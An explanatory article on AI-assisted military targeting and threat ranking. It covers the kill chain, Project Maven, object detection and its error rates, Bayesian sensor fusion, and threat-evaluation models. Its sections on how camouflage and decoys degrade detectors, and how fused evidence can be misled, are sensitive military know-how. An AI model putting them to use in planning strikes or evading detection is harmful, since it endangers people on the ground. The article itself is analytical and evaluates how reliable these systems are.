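# AI-assisted targeting and threat ranking in air combat planning

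## How an air force gets from a detection to a weapon release

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to help military staff find objects in sensor data, decide which matter, match weapons and aircraft to them, and plan the missions. Air forces want it chiefly because it saves time. A drone camera can pick up a vehicle in a moment, but people then have to work out what the vehicle is, whether the law and their orders allow an attack on it, which aircraft can reach it, and who can authorize the strike. The sensor-to-shooter chain, which many writers call the kill chain, is all the steps between a sensor detecting something and someone using a weapon against it.

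Targeting predates AI software and involves more than the software does. *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), a U.S. Air Force publication, gives the current American definition of targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, in light of the commander's objectives, operational requirements, available capabilities and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may fight). The response can be a bomb or another action, such as jamming a radar. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out that the public tends to use the word only for the airstrike. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, they describe targeting as beginning well before that, with goals, intelligence and legal direction.

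### The six steps

American doctrine divides the chain into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, revised on 1 May 2026, is a detailed public account. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the revision includes recent changes to dynamic targeting, which the newsletter does not list, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm. The earlier edition goes through the steps one at a time. It prescribes what staff should do and does not record how any particular strike went.

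Suppose the enemy has a truck that carries and fires ballistic missiles. It spends most of the day under cover, then drives out, fires and leaves. The find step begins before anyone has seen the truck, when intelligence staff work out where such trucks are likely to appear and point sensors at those places. Then an analyst watching drone video sees a long vehicle leave a tree line and reports it as a possible launcher.

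To fix the launcher, analysts turn more sensors on it until they are confident what it is and know its position well enough to aim a weapon at it. This may require taking a drone off another job, a decision that operations staff can often make themselves but that sometimes falls to the air commander. Combat identification, the process of deciding whether a tracked object is friendly, hostile or neutral and what type it is, also starts at this stage. Where possible, the U.S. Air Force also identifies the object's intent, which staff may infer from its path relative to friendly forces. Staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed, which determines how quickly everyone else must work.

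The third step is to maintain a track, which is a sensor system's running estimate of one object's position and movement. If the launcher drives into a tunnel and the sensors lose it, the analysts have to fix its position again and perhaps find it again. After a launch, analysts can also run a recorded track backwards to follow the launcher to the depot it came from.

In the fourth step, called "target", operations staff decide what to do about the launcher and get permission to do it. They choose the effect they want, pick an aircraft and a weapon, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. They check the no-strike list, the list of restricted targets, the rules of engagement and the measures that protect friendly ground troops. This work includes target validation, which confirms that the launcher matches its description in the record and that forces may lawfully attack it. A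 judge advocate, the military's legal adviser, advises on the law of war and on how to interpret the rules of engagement.

A commander then approves or refuses. The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, can delegate this authority to the air commander, who can pass it down to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. Tollast and colleagues note that ministers and senior officials keep some decisions on very sensitive targets for themselves. This step can be the longest of the six because there are so many requirements to satisfy.

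In the engage step, the operations centre confirms that the launcher is hostile and issues the order. A battle manager, the officer or crew member who directs aircraft and assigns tasks during the fight, may relay the clearance from a ground station or an AWACS radar aircraft. The pilot must understand the order and release the weapon only under its conditions. The U.S. Air Force holds the commander's staff, the subordinate command posts and the aircrew jointly responsible for complying with the rules of engagement.

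After the attack, analysts compare new imagery with the effect the staff requested. In its 2026 instruction, the U.S. Air Force assigns targeting analysts at the flying unit to review the aircraft's weapon system video for a first damage report. If the truck survived, a quick assessment allows a second attack before it disappears.

The listed steps need not happen strictly one after another. An armed drone's crew can find and fix the launcher almost at once, and may be able to engage it without a long round of approvals. For time-sensitive targets, the Air Force advises staff to carry out steps at the same time where they can. For example, a lawyer can read the rules while an analyst is still refining the coordinates.

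### The air operations centre and the daily order

Most of the people described here work in or for an air operations centre, the headquarters from which the air commander plans, assigns and monitors flying across a theatre of war. Its strategy division turns the commander's aims into guidance, its plans division prepares future missions, its combat operations division runs the missions now in the air, and its intelligence division supports the other three. Targeting centres far from the theatre do some of the work. After the 2011 air campaign over Libya, Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded US air forces in Africa, credited one such centre with developing about 75 percent of her targets and 90 percent of the calculations that matched weapons to them.

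The centre's main product is the air tasking order, which tells each unit what to fly, against what and when, normally for a period of 24 hours. Detailed planning starts about 72 hours before that period opens. The work passes through six stages, which are easy to confuse with the six steps of the chain:

1. setting objectives and guidance
2. developing targets
3. choosing weapons and allocating aircraft
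4. writing and sending out the order
5. planning and flying the missions
6. assessing the results

Because a new period begins every day and each order takes about three days to prepare, staff usually work on five orders at once, one each in strategy, detailed planning, production, execution and assessment.

The cycle takes three days largely for physical reasons. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) lists the time that ground crews need to prepare aircraft and that aircrews need to plan and then fly in from distant airfields. Software can shorten the staff work within the cycle, but not the time it takes to load weapons or fly a thousand kilometres.

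In deliberate targeting, staff prepare strikes in time to include them in the air tasking order. In dynamic targeting, forces strike targets that staff found, or that changed, too late for that order. According to the U.S. Air Force, either method can apply to both buildings and vehicles. If analysts learn on Monday that a mobile launcher will be at a certain depot on Thursday, planners can put it in Thursday's order. A building that analysts have watched for weeks may become worth attacking only when a particular person walks in, after the order has been issued.

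A deliberate target gets more scrutiny than a dynamic one. Specialists in the wider intelligence community check the evidence behind it, staff rank it against every other proposed target, and the joint force commander approves the ranked list. At the flying unit, targeting analysts check again that the weapon suits the target and send any change back to the authority that approved the strike. For missions in the published order, the air commander normally delegates the authority to engage to the crews. For a dynamic target, staff must do the same kinds of checks in much less time, sometimes minutes, and the crew may need a separate clearance from a battle manager or a controller on the ground.

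An air force can strike within minutes of a detection because planners have prepared for unexpected targets. They keep armed aircraft on alert or in the air, with tankers to refuel them, and mark out areas in advance where crews can attack with less coordination. They can also divert an aircraft from a lesser target. The U.S. Air Force calls it a misperception that anyone who wants an airstrike must ask three or four days ahead. The joint force commander requires an immediate response to some targets, which doctrine calls time-sensitive, and will take aircraft and sensors away from other work to get it. Tollast and colleagues add that a commander with so little time may instead have to accept more risk.

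Working at speed carries a known risk even without AI. Staff absorbed in the daily rhythm can lose sight of why they are striking anything, and the U.S. Air Force warns that execution can then become "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". The pressure grows with the number of targets. Counter-terrorism campaigns, as Tollast and colleagues describe them, might produce one planned operation every few weeks and several dynamic ones a day, whereas a war between industrial states may produce hundreds of targets daily.

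### Targets and threats

A target is something one side chooses to strike, while a threat is something coming at that side, such as a bomber, a cruise missile or an attack drone. Staff rank targets by what an attack would achieve. The U.S. Air Force holds that a target matters only to the extent that it supports enemy capabilities or actions that one's own side must affect to reach its objectives. Staff rank threats by what they can hit, how much harm they would do there and how soon they will arrive. A commander who is short of aircraft can leave a target until the next day but cannot delay the response to an incoming missile.

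The organisation reflects the difference between targets and threats. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) places defence against aircraft and missiles under counterair operations and assigns it a separate role, the area air defence commander, though the air commander typically holds that post as well. A missile launcher parked in its depot is a target, and the missile it fires is a threat. While its crew is preparing to fire, the launcher is in effect both, and staff may move it up the target list because of the danger it poses to friendly forces.

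### Three kinds of software

Image-recognition models, trained on large collections of example pictures, find and label objects such as vehicles in video and satellite images. Optimisation and rule-based algorithms use explicit formulas and rules to calculate a ranking or an allocation from database records such as distances, fuel and weapon stocks. Large language models, trained on very large bodies of text, answer questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and draft plans.

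Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and planning platform, combines all three jobs. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, image models put a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. A former Maven technology chief says the language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out who does what, with which means and when.

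The three also fail in different ways. An image model can label a fuel tanker as a launcher. A ranking algorithm will carry that error forward, because its input is the database entry, not the vehicle itself. A language model can produce a fluent plan that contains a false statement.

None of this software is a weapon, though the same image model could serve in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person, while an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference is whether a person has to act between the machine's output and the shot. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven Smart System, the user selects a detected target, compares the available assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and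 orders the attack. That makes the system decision support. Governments have written rules on how much judgement must go into such an order.

### From Scud hunting to Project Maven

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and coalition aircrews hunted those launchers for weeks with almost no confirmed success. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military had a dedicated cell for time-critical targets. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the cell had more than two thousand staff and was widely regarded as the most efficient targeting cell in American military history. Targeting could be fast, but it took many people. Drones then worsened the shortage of people by recording more video over Iraq and Afghanistan than the trained analysts could watch, and some of the footage went unreviewed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel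 who became Project Maven's founding director, later estimated that staff had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to this work, beginning with software to search drone footage for objects of interest. Google was an early contractor. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) recounts that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's part in the project, and several engineers resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it has since removed those restrictions. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industry partner. CSIS dates this to shortly after Google's withdrawal, while Pigman dates it to 2024. The project has since grown well beyond drone video, and Maven Smart System is one of its products.

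## Detecting an object and identifying what it is

Before anyone can rank a missile launcher or send an aircraft after it, staff and software have to establish that an object is there and what it is. This takes five separate tasks, all of which people tend to call "identifying" in everyday speech.

Detection means finding an object in an image, a radar return or a radio signal. Tracking joins successive detections of one object into a track. Classification assigns the object to a type, such as bus, tank or launcher. Combat identification also determines whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Target validation checks the proposed target against its record and the law.

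Each step in identifying a target can fail even when the steps before it succeed. Suppose a drone camera films a long truck on a road, and an image model correctly detects it and draws a box around it. The truck then goes under a bridge just as a bus comes out, and the tracking software follows the bus instead, so everything staff had learned about the truck is now recorded under the bus. Even if the software tracks the truck correctly, the classifier may label it a fuel tanker when it is a launcher. If the classifier gets the type right, staff can still mistake the launcher's owner, because both sides in a war may drive the same model. Mistakes about ownership are also one way that forces shoot down friendly aircraft. And if the launcher is hostile, staff may approve the strike without noticing that it has parked in a hospital yard.

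Validation can also fail because a record is out of date. A cruise missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. According to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school had been inside a naval compound until a wall separated it from the rest sometime between 2013 and 2016.

An image model only detects and classifies objects. A photograph may show markings on a vehicle, but it seldom shows who is driving or what the rules permit. Lawfare recounts that a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed 10 civilians, including seven children, because US forces had misidentified their targets. A better detector would also have found those people, without correcting the mistake about who they were.

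### From pixels to a labelled box

The model receives an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. It is a neural network, a long series of calculations with very many adjustable settings. To train it, people draw boxes around the objects in example pictures and label each one. A training program compares the network's output with those boxes and labels, then adjusts the settings to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times.

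For each of many candidate positions in a new picture, the network produces four numbers that place a rectangle and a score between 0 and 1 for every type of object on its list. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes how YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, does both in a single network that takes in the full image, which makes it fast enough for live video. The software then discards low-scoring rectangles and, in many designs, any duplicates that overlap a better one. The analyst sees each remaining rectangle with a caption such as "launcher 0.87". Most such networks can choose only from their own list, so they label an unlisted type of vehicle as something similar or don't draw a box around it.

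Someone has to set the minimum score at which the software shows a detection. With a lower minimum, the software finds more launchers but also labels more tankers as launchers. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) set the minimum at 0.35 for a model that drew boxes on pictures automatically, then corrected false and missing boxes by eye.

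A score of 0.87 means an 87 percent chance that the label is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 boxes with that score are correct. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and a model calibrated on one set of images may not be calibrated on another.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that had learned from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said in remarks that Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) picked up that month. The 90 percent in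 the headline was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the errors, and blamed the training data. The example illustrates one way a system can fail, but his figures are a spoken estimate about one experimental program, given without the number of images, so they are weak evidence of how often other systems fail.

Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms in Somalia processed each video frame separately. They detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next, which made the boxes on the screen flicker. They also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Maven's staff sent someone to work among the analysts and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with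 an outline box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Manson also said that sea spray on the lens of a small drone boat could break the tracking of a ship.

### Rare objects and false alarms

Even a detector with good test results can produce mostly false alarms when the object it looks for is rare. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 50 of them are launchers. If the detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 2 percent of the other 9,950 vehicles, analysts receive 45 correct flags and 199 false alarms. Only about 18 percent of the 244 flags point to a launcher.

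The detector still classified 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 98 percent accurate. But software that never flagged anything would be 99.5 percent accurate. Engineers therefore report recall, the share of launchers that the detector flags (here 90 percent), and precision, the share of flags that are launchers (here 18 percent). An analyst looking at a flag needs to know the precision, which a test on curated pictures will greatly overstate if half the vehicles in them are launchers.

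Precision also depends on where people point the cameras. If intelligence staff send the drone to a depot where 50 of the 100 vehicles are launchers, the same detector gives 45 correct flags and one false alarm, so about 98 percent of its flags are right. To reach even 90 percent among the original 10,000 vehicles, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent. Narrowing the search or checking each flag with another sensor is usually easier.

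### Combining reports from several sensors

Sensor fusion is the combining of reports from several sensors into one estimate. The standard mathematics for it is Bayesian updating, which starts from how likely something was before a report came in and adjusts that figure according to how much more often the report occurs when the thing is true than when it is false. In odds form the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if it is a launcher ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

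Before any report, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The image model flags launchers 90 percent of the time and other vehicles 2 percent of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45. The new odds are 45 to 199, which is the same 18 percent probability as before.

Suppose a receiver also detects launcher-crew radio signals from 60 percent of launchers and, through error or coincidence, from 3 percent of other vehicles. A detected signal then multiplies the odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher by 20, to 900 to 199, which is a probability of about 82 percent. Counting vehicles gives the same answer, because the receiver detects signals from 27 of the 45 launchers that the image model flagged and from about 6 of the 199 false alarms. If the receiver detects no signal, the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher falls to about 8.5 percent.

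An air force that acts only on vehicles with both signs also misses more launchers. It considers 27 of the 50, compared with 45 when it used the camera alone. Staff have to decide whether a missed launcher or a wrong strike is worse, which the formula cannot determine.

The calculation assumes that the sensors err independently and that both reports concern the same vehicle. A second image model running on the same video will often misidentify the same tanker for the same reason, so treating its ratio as independent evidence would count one error twice and produce a high probability. If the radio signal came from a truck 200 metres down the road, the software has attached good evidence to the wrong track.

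Putting many feeds on one map does not by itself weigh them in this way. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview published as a machine-made transcript, Manson said Maven Smart System takes in about 179 data feeds. A user who sees three markers on one spot still has to know whether they come from three sensors or from one report that arrived by three routes.

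### How reliable recognition is in tests

In figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. A brief search found no newer figures. These are out of date because the software has had more than two years of further training. They are also hard to compare with other tests without the number of images, the mix of objects and the rule for a correct answer. They are consistent with a remark by the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, the US Army's academy, that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

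Open research reports newer results and describes how the tests were run, but it covers other models. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision. They count a box as correct if its label is right and it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The researchers then lower the confidence limit step by step, so that the model finds more objects but also raises more false alarms, and average the precision (the share of the model's boxes that are correct) across those steps. A perfect detector scores 100, but a score of 57 does not mean that the model recognises 57 out of 100 vehicles.

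Liezenga and colleagues, from European research institutes and defence companies, presented one such test in May 2026. They ran eight kinds of publicly available detector, trained mainly on civilian images, on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway that none of the developers could have used in training. The best model scored 29.3 when a predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the object's true box by at least 50 percent. On objects seen from the air that were smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, no model scored above 10 on a stricter measure that also rewards tighter boxes.

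Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the best score for aerial views from 18.7 to 27.1 but lowered the best score for ground views from 29.7 to 21.9. All the aerial views came from France and all the ground views from Norway, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

These scores understate how well the models would work in use. Some boxes counted as wrong only because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which matters little to someone who wants to know whether a tank is there. But the researchers also made the test easier by merging tanks, cars and buses into the single class "vehicle". The test measured only detection, so a person would still have had to work out which vehicles posed a threat. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military recognition still needs training on military footage, and the results support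 that conclusion.

### Unfamiliar scenes, camouflage and decoys

A neural network learns whatever features of the training pictures predict the label. These can be features of the object, such as the shape of a turret, or incidental features of the pictures. If most pictures of launchers show sand, the network uses sand as part of the evidence for a launcher. Engineers call these incidental features shortcuts, and they use the term domain shift for the difference between the training pictures and the scenes the model processes later. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, lists weather, road layout, vehicle types, image resolution, lighting and camera angle among the factors that degrade detection from the air. Infrared cameras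 depend less on daylight, but domain shift still affects infrared detection. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, a 2026 paper on infrared drone footage, describes substantial shifts both between collections and within them.

Maven ran into this problem in Ukraine in early 2022. According to Bateman and Manson, the algorithms were not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". American staff gathered more satellite imagery, pressed their suppliers for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight on the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to detect objects. Retraining can evidently fix such a failure when many examples of the target are in view. Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle are much harder to get than the pictures a carmaker can take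 of pedestrians. Manson also says that automatic target recognition on board drones "has not been successful". Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but developers delivered them late and had trouble fitting them to drones from many manufacturers.

An enemy can deliberately cause a domain shift by camouflaging its vehicles. Stein and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types, then tested it on 190 uncamouflaged and 303 camouflaged vehicles of seven of those types. It scored 86.6 on the uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground in which a person can plainly see the vehicle, so the main difficulty was telling apart the seven types, six of which have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks.

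The researchers then tried adding altered copies of the training photographs, some with black bars across the picture and some with camouflage that an image generator had painted on:

| Training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
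| With generated camouflage added | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Branches and nets reduce detection most because they break up the vehicle's outline. Multispectral covering, a material made to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, changes the surface but leaves much of the shape visible to an ordinary camera. Adding even crude black bars to the training images helps against foliage and netting, apparently because the model learns to recognize partly hidden vehicles. Training on generated pictures helps more when the generator can produce convincing branches or nets. It could not produce convincing multispectral covering, and the score fell. After the researchers adjusted the generator with 14 real examples, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 with a larger share of generated pictures. The test used one detector and few images per type, and only 69 images showed multispectral covering,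 so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

A decoy supplies the features that the model has learned to recognize, whereas camouflage removes them. If an inflatable launcher has the right outline, a high score is correct as a measure of how closely the picture resembles a launcher, but the model cannot determine whether the object can fire. More training pictures help only if the decoy looks different from a real launcher.

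A second sensor helps if the decoy fools only the first. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the enemy adds 50 decoys that look like launchers and carry transmitters that match a real launcher crew's signals. The camera and the receiver together now pass 27 launchers, 27 decoys and about 6 ordinary vehicles. The share of correct flags falls from 82 to 45 percent, even though the software has not changed. An analyst who still trusts the old figure will send about half the weapons to the wrong place.

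### Project Overwatch

Fighter pilots have less time to identify an object and usually have no picture of it. They normally fight beyond visual range and depend on software that turns sensor readings into symbols on a display. On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown an AI model for combat identification in an F-35, a fighter the company builds. The company calls the work Project Overwatch and describes the flight, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, as the first in which a tactical AI model generated an independent combat identification on the pilot's display.

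The model works on emitters, which normally means sources of radio signals such as radars and communications sets. According to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026), these are hard to identify because an unfamiliar transmission may come from a new weapon or from a well-known radar that has switched to another mode. Lockheed Martin claims that the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and shortened the pilot's decision time. Engineers then labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight.

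Lockheed Martin's announcement supports the claim that the model ran on the F-35's own computers and put an answer on the display. It is not known whether the model's answers were right more often than those of the aircraft's existing software. The company has published no error rate, number of emitters, time saved in seconds or comparison with that software, and it has not said how varied or deceptive the signals at Nellis were. Breaking Defense called the release "sparse on details" and established that Lockheed Martin paid for the work itself, without a specific Air Force contract.

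The retraining claim may prove the more useful part. At present a US Air Force wing in Florida analyses new emissions and sends updated data files to aircraft around the world, which takes months for some older types but only hours for a growing number of systems. For those newer systems, a model that engineers can retrain in minutes saves hours at most. Fast retraining also doesn't ensure that labels are correct, and if engineers label a new signal wrongly, every aircraft that receives the update will repeat the mistake on the next flight. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) adds that good training data are scarce because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do. It is also easier to identify a radar's type from its signal than to identify its owner, so where several countries operate the same radar, telling friend from foe requires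 other evidence.

### The object that no sensor reports

All of these methods start from a detection. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, an Iranian drone struck a US Army command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. Soldiers had taken shelter at about 7 a.m. after alarms. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they removed their helmets and returned to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. The Army's investigation found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to the Associated Press account in The Straits Times, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

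Software that ranks threats works through a list of tracks. A drone that no sensor detects has no track, so the operator's screen looks the same as it would if the drone were not there. The drone gets no rank, no interceptor and no warning, however good the ranking formula is.

Nothing detected this drone, and the Army and some of its soldiers still disagree about whether air defences missed it or the site had hardly any. The Army's report states that "every effort" was made to prevent casualties and that all US bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*, the report also says that forces intercepted most of the Iranian strikes. One soldier, whose name the Army blacked out, told investigators he knew of no air defence at the site. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who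 survived the attack and complained to Congress, says it had "no dedicated protection" against such drones. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the port's only air defence was a Patriot anti-missile battery near another base, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. Neither account blames AI software, so the case doesn't show how well such software works.

Investigators knew from the explosion at Port Shuaiba that something had got through. When no model flags a launcher and no analyst notices it, there is no such evidence of the miss. A unit that checks only the software's flags can count how many are false, but not how many launchers the software missed. To measure that, testers need footage in which they already know where every object is.

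## Ranking threats as they approach

A crew under attack may have dozens of tracks on its screens but time to deal with only a few. Threat evaluation means estimating how dangerous each track is to whatever the crew is defending, then ranking the tracks. In *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a study for Australia's defence research agency, Hammond (2017) explains that modern fire control systems can rank tracks automatically or leave the job to a ship's warfare officer. Officers choose between the two based on the number of threats and the time available. A person may catch an error that the software would miss, but may also take too long.

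### Capability, intent and closeness

Hammond divides the evidence into capability, intent and proximity, as is common in the research literature. Capability is an object's ability to do damage. It depends on the type of aircraft or missile, the weapons it carries, their range and how much fuel it has. Once the crew knows the type, it can look up most of the rest.

Proximity covers distance, speed, direction and time to impact. The usual calculation starts from the closest point of approach, the place where the object will come nearest to the ship if neither changes course. The predicted time to impact is the time the object needs to reach that point plus the time it would need to fly from there to the ship.

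Suppose a jet flies at 250 metres per second along a line that passes 10 kilometres from a ship, and it is 30 kilometres from the closest point on that line. It needs 120 seconds to reach that point and another 40 to reach the ship, for a total of 160 seconds. If the jet turned towards the ship now, it would cover only 31.6 kilometres and arrive in about 126 seconds, and a missile fired from it could arrive sooner. The formula is therefore useful for comparing tracks, but it does not give the shortest warning the crew might get.

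Intent is whether the people controlling the object mean to attack. No sensor measures it, so staff infer it from the object's heading, manoeuvres and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), whether its fire control radar is on, and the political situation. IFF equipment sends a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should return the right code. A wrong or missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* explains that intent is hard to model because every mind is different and the attributes that matter may be difficult to measure or even define.

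The ranking also depends on what the crew is protecting. A bomber heading for an airfield threatens the airfield more than it threatens a radar station 80 kilometres away. The system in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* therefore gives each aircraft a separate threat value for each defended asset.

### Rules and expert weights

The simplest software follows if-then rules that specialists wrote in advance. One rule might assign a high threat level to any fast, descending object that does not answer IFF. The specialists have to set the limits, such as what speed counts as fast, and the software needs a definite value for each attribute. A crew can read the rules and see why an object got its threat level.

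Fixed limits cause trouble when measurements are uncertain. A rule that defines "fast" as more than 300 metres per second classifies a track at 299 differently from one at 301, although the radar may not be accurate enough to tell them apart. Hammond considers rules unsatisfactory for anything beyond simple assessments, because most information about threats is uncertain or incomplete.

In *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Sahni and Das (2026) replace the sharp limits with fuzzy sets, in which a track can be partly "fast". They then ask experts to compare options two at a time and convert the answers into numbers. For example, if closeness and speed are the only attributes and experts judge closeness three times as important, the weights are 0.75 for closeness and 0.25 for speed. Finally, they rank the tracks by how near each is to an imaginary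 worst threat and how far it is from an imaginary harmless one.

Sahni and Das ran their method in simulation. A simulation can show that the method ranks threats consistently, but the ranking still depends on the experts' opinions. If those experts gained their experience against bombers, their weights may work poorly for drones.

### Bayesian and evidential networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those that depend on it. Each fact has a table of probabilities, which can come from experts or recorded data. When a sensor reports new information, the software updates the linked probabilities by the same rule as in sensor fusion. In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) reviewed earlier methods and then built such a system for air defence. They chose a Bayesian network because it can handle imperfect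 observations.

Hammond works through a network with only three facts: whether a target is capable, whether it has hostile intent and whether it is a threat. He assumes a 90 percent chance that the target is capable. A capable target has hostile intent with a probability of 0.7, and an incapable one with a probability of 0.2. The last table gives the chance that the target is a threat in each combination, and multiplying along each path gives:

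| Capable? | Hostile intent? | Chance of this combination | Chance it is a threat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.630 |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| No | No | 0.08 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

The products add up to 0.661, so the probability that the target is a threat is about 66 percent. Intent, which sensors cannot measure, matters most in this example. If the crew learned that the intent was hostile, the probability would rise to about 98 percent, and if they learned that it was not hostile, the probability would fall to about 8 percent. Learning for certain that the target was capable would raise the probability only to 73 percent.

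A Bayesian network also needs a probability in every cell of every table, even where nobody has evidence. A probability of 0.5 can mean that good evidence points equally both ways, or that the crew knows nothing. Evidential networks distinguish these cases by leaving some belief uncommitted. Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues used them in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* to estimate threat from evidence about intent and capability. Hammond adapted their software to ships.

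Suppose an officer is between 70 and 90 percent confident that a target whose fire control radar is on will release a weapon. In Hammond's notation, 0.7 of the belief goes to "it will release", 0.1 to "it will not" and 0.2 to neither. To rank tracks, the software has to turn this into one number per track. The standard conversion splits the uncommitted belief equally, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. If the screen displays only the 0.8, the officer can't see that 0.2 of the belief was uncommitted, which is the information the harder mathematics was used to preserve.

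### Models that learn to rank

A learned model derives its scoring from examples, so engineers do not have to choose the weights. But it needs many examples with known answers, which are scarce. Radar records how an aircraft flew but not what its pilot intended, and if a crew shot the aircraft down, nobody can know what it would have done next.

One way around the shortage is to generate the labels with rules. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction (2026)* labels stretches of flight as attacking or non-attacking by applying rules to the geometry of the encounter. A first model estimates the target's type, representing uncertainty as a spread of belief over several types. The paper sorts these types into three threat levels by weapons, role and strategic purpose. A second model predicts an attack from six numbers, three for the threat levels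 and three for the geometry, so it can still flag a target of a less dangerous type that behaves threateningly. A good test result on such data shows that the model's predictions match the rule-based labels, but not whether the model can predict what real pilots do.

Reinforcement learning does not need labelled answers. A program makes many choices in a simulated fight, and training adjusts it towards the choices that led to good outcomes. Sun, Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Eval-PPO*, trained a threat evaluator this way because threat evaluation lacks explicit labels. They used a tower-defence game, in which a player protects a position against waves of attackers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, took the same approach, and their evaluator also accounts for the state of the player's own forces. The evaluators in both papers choose among enemy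 units. The games contain no airliners or friendly jets with broken transponders, so a program can become very good at them without ever having to determine whether a track is hostile.

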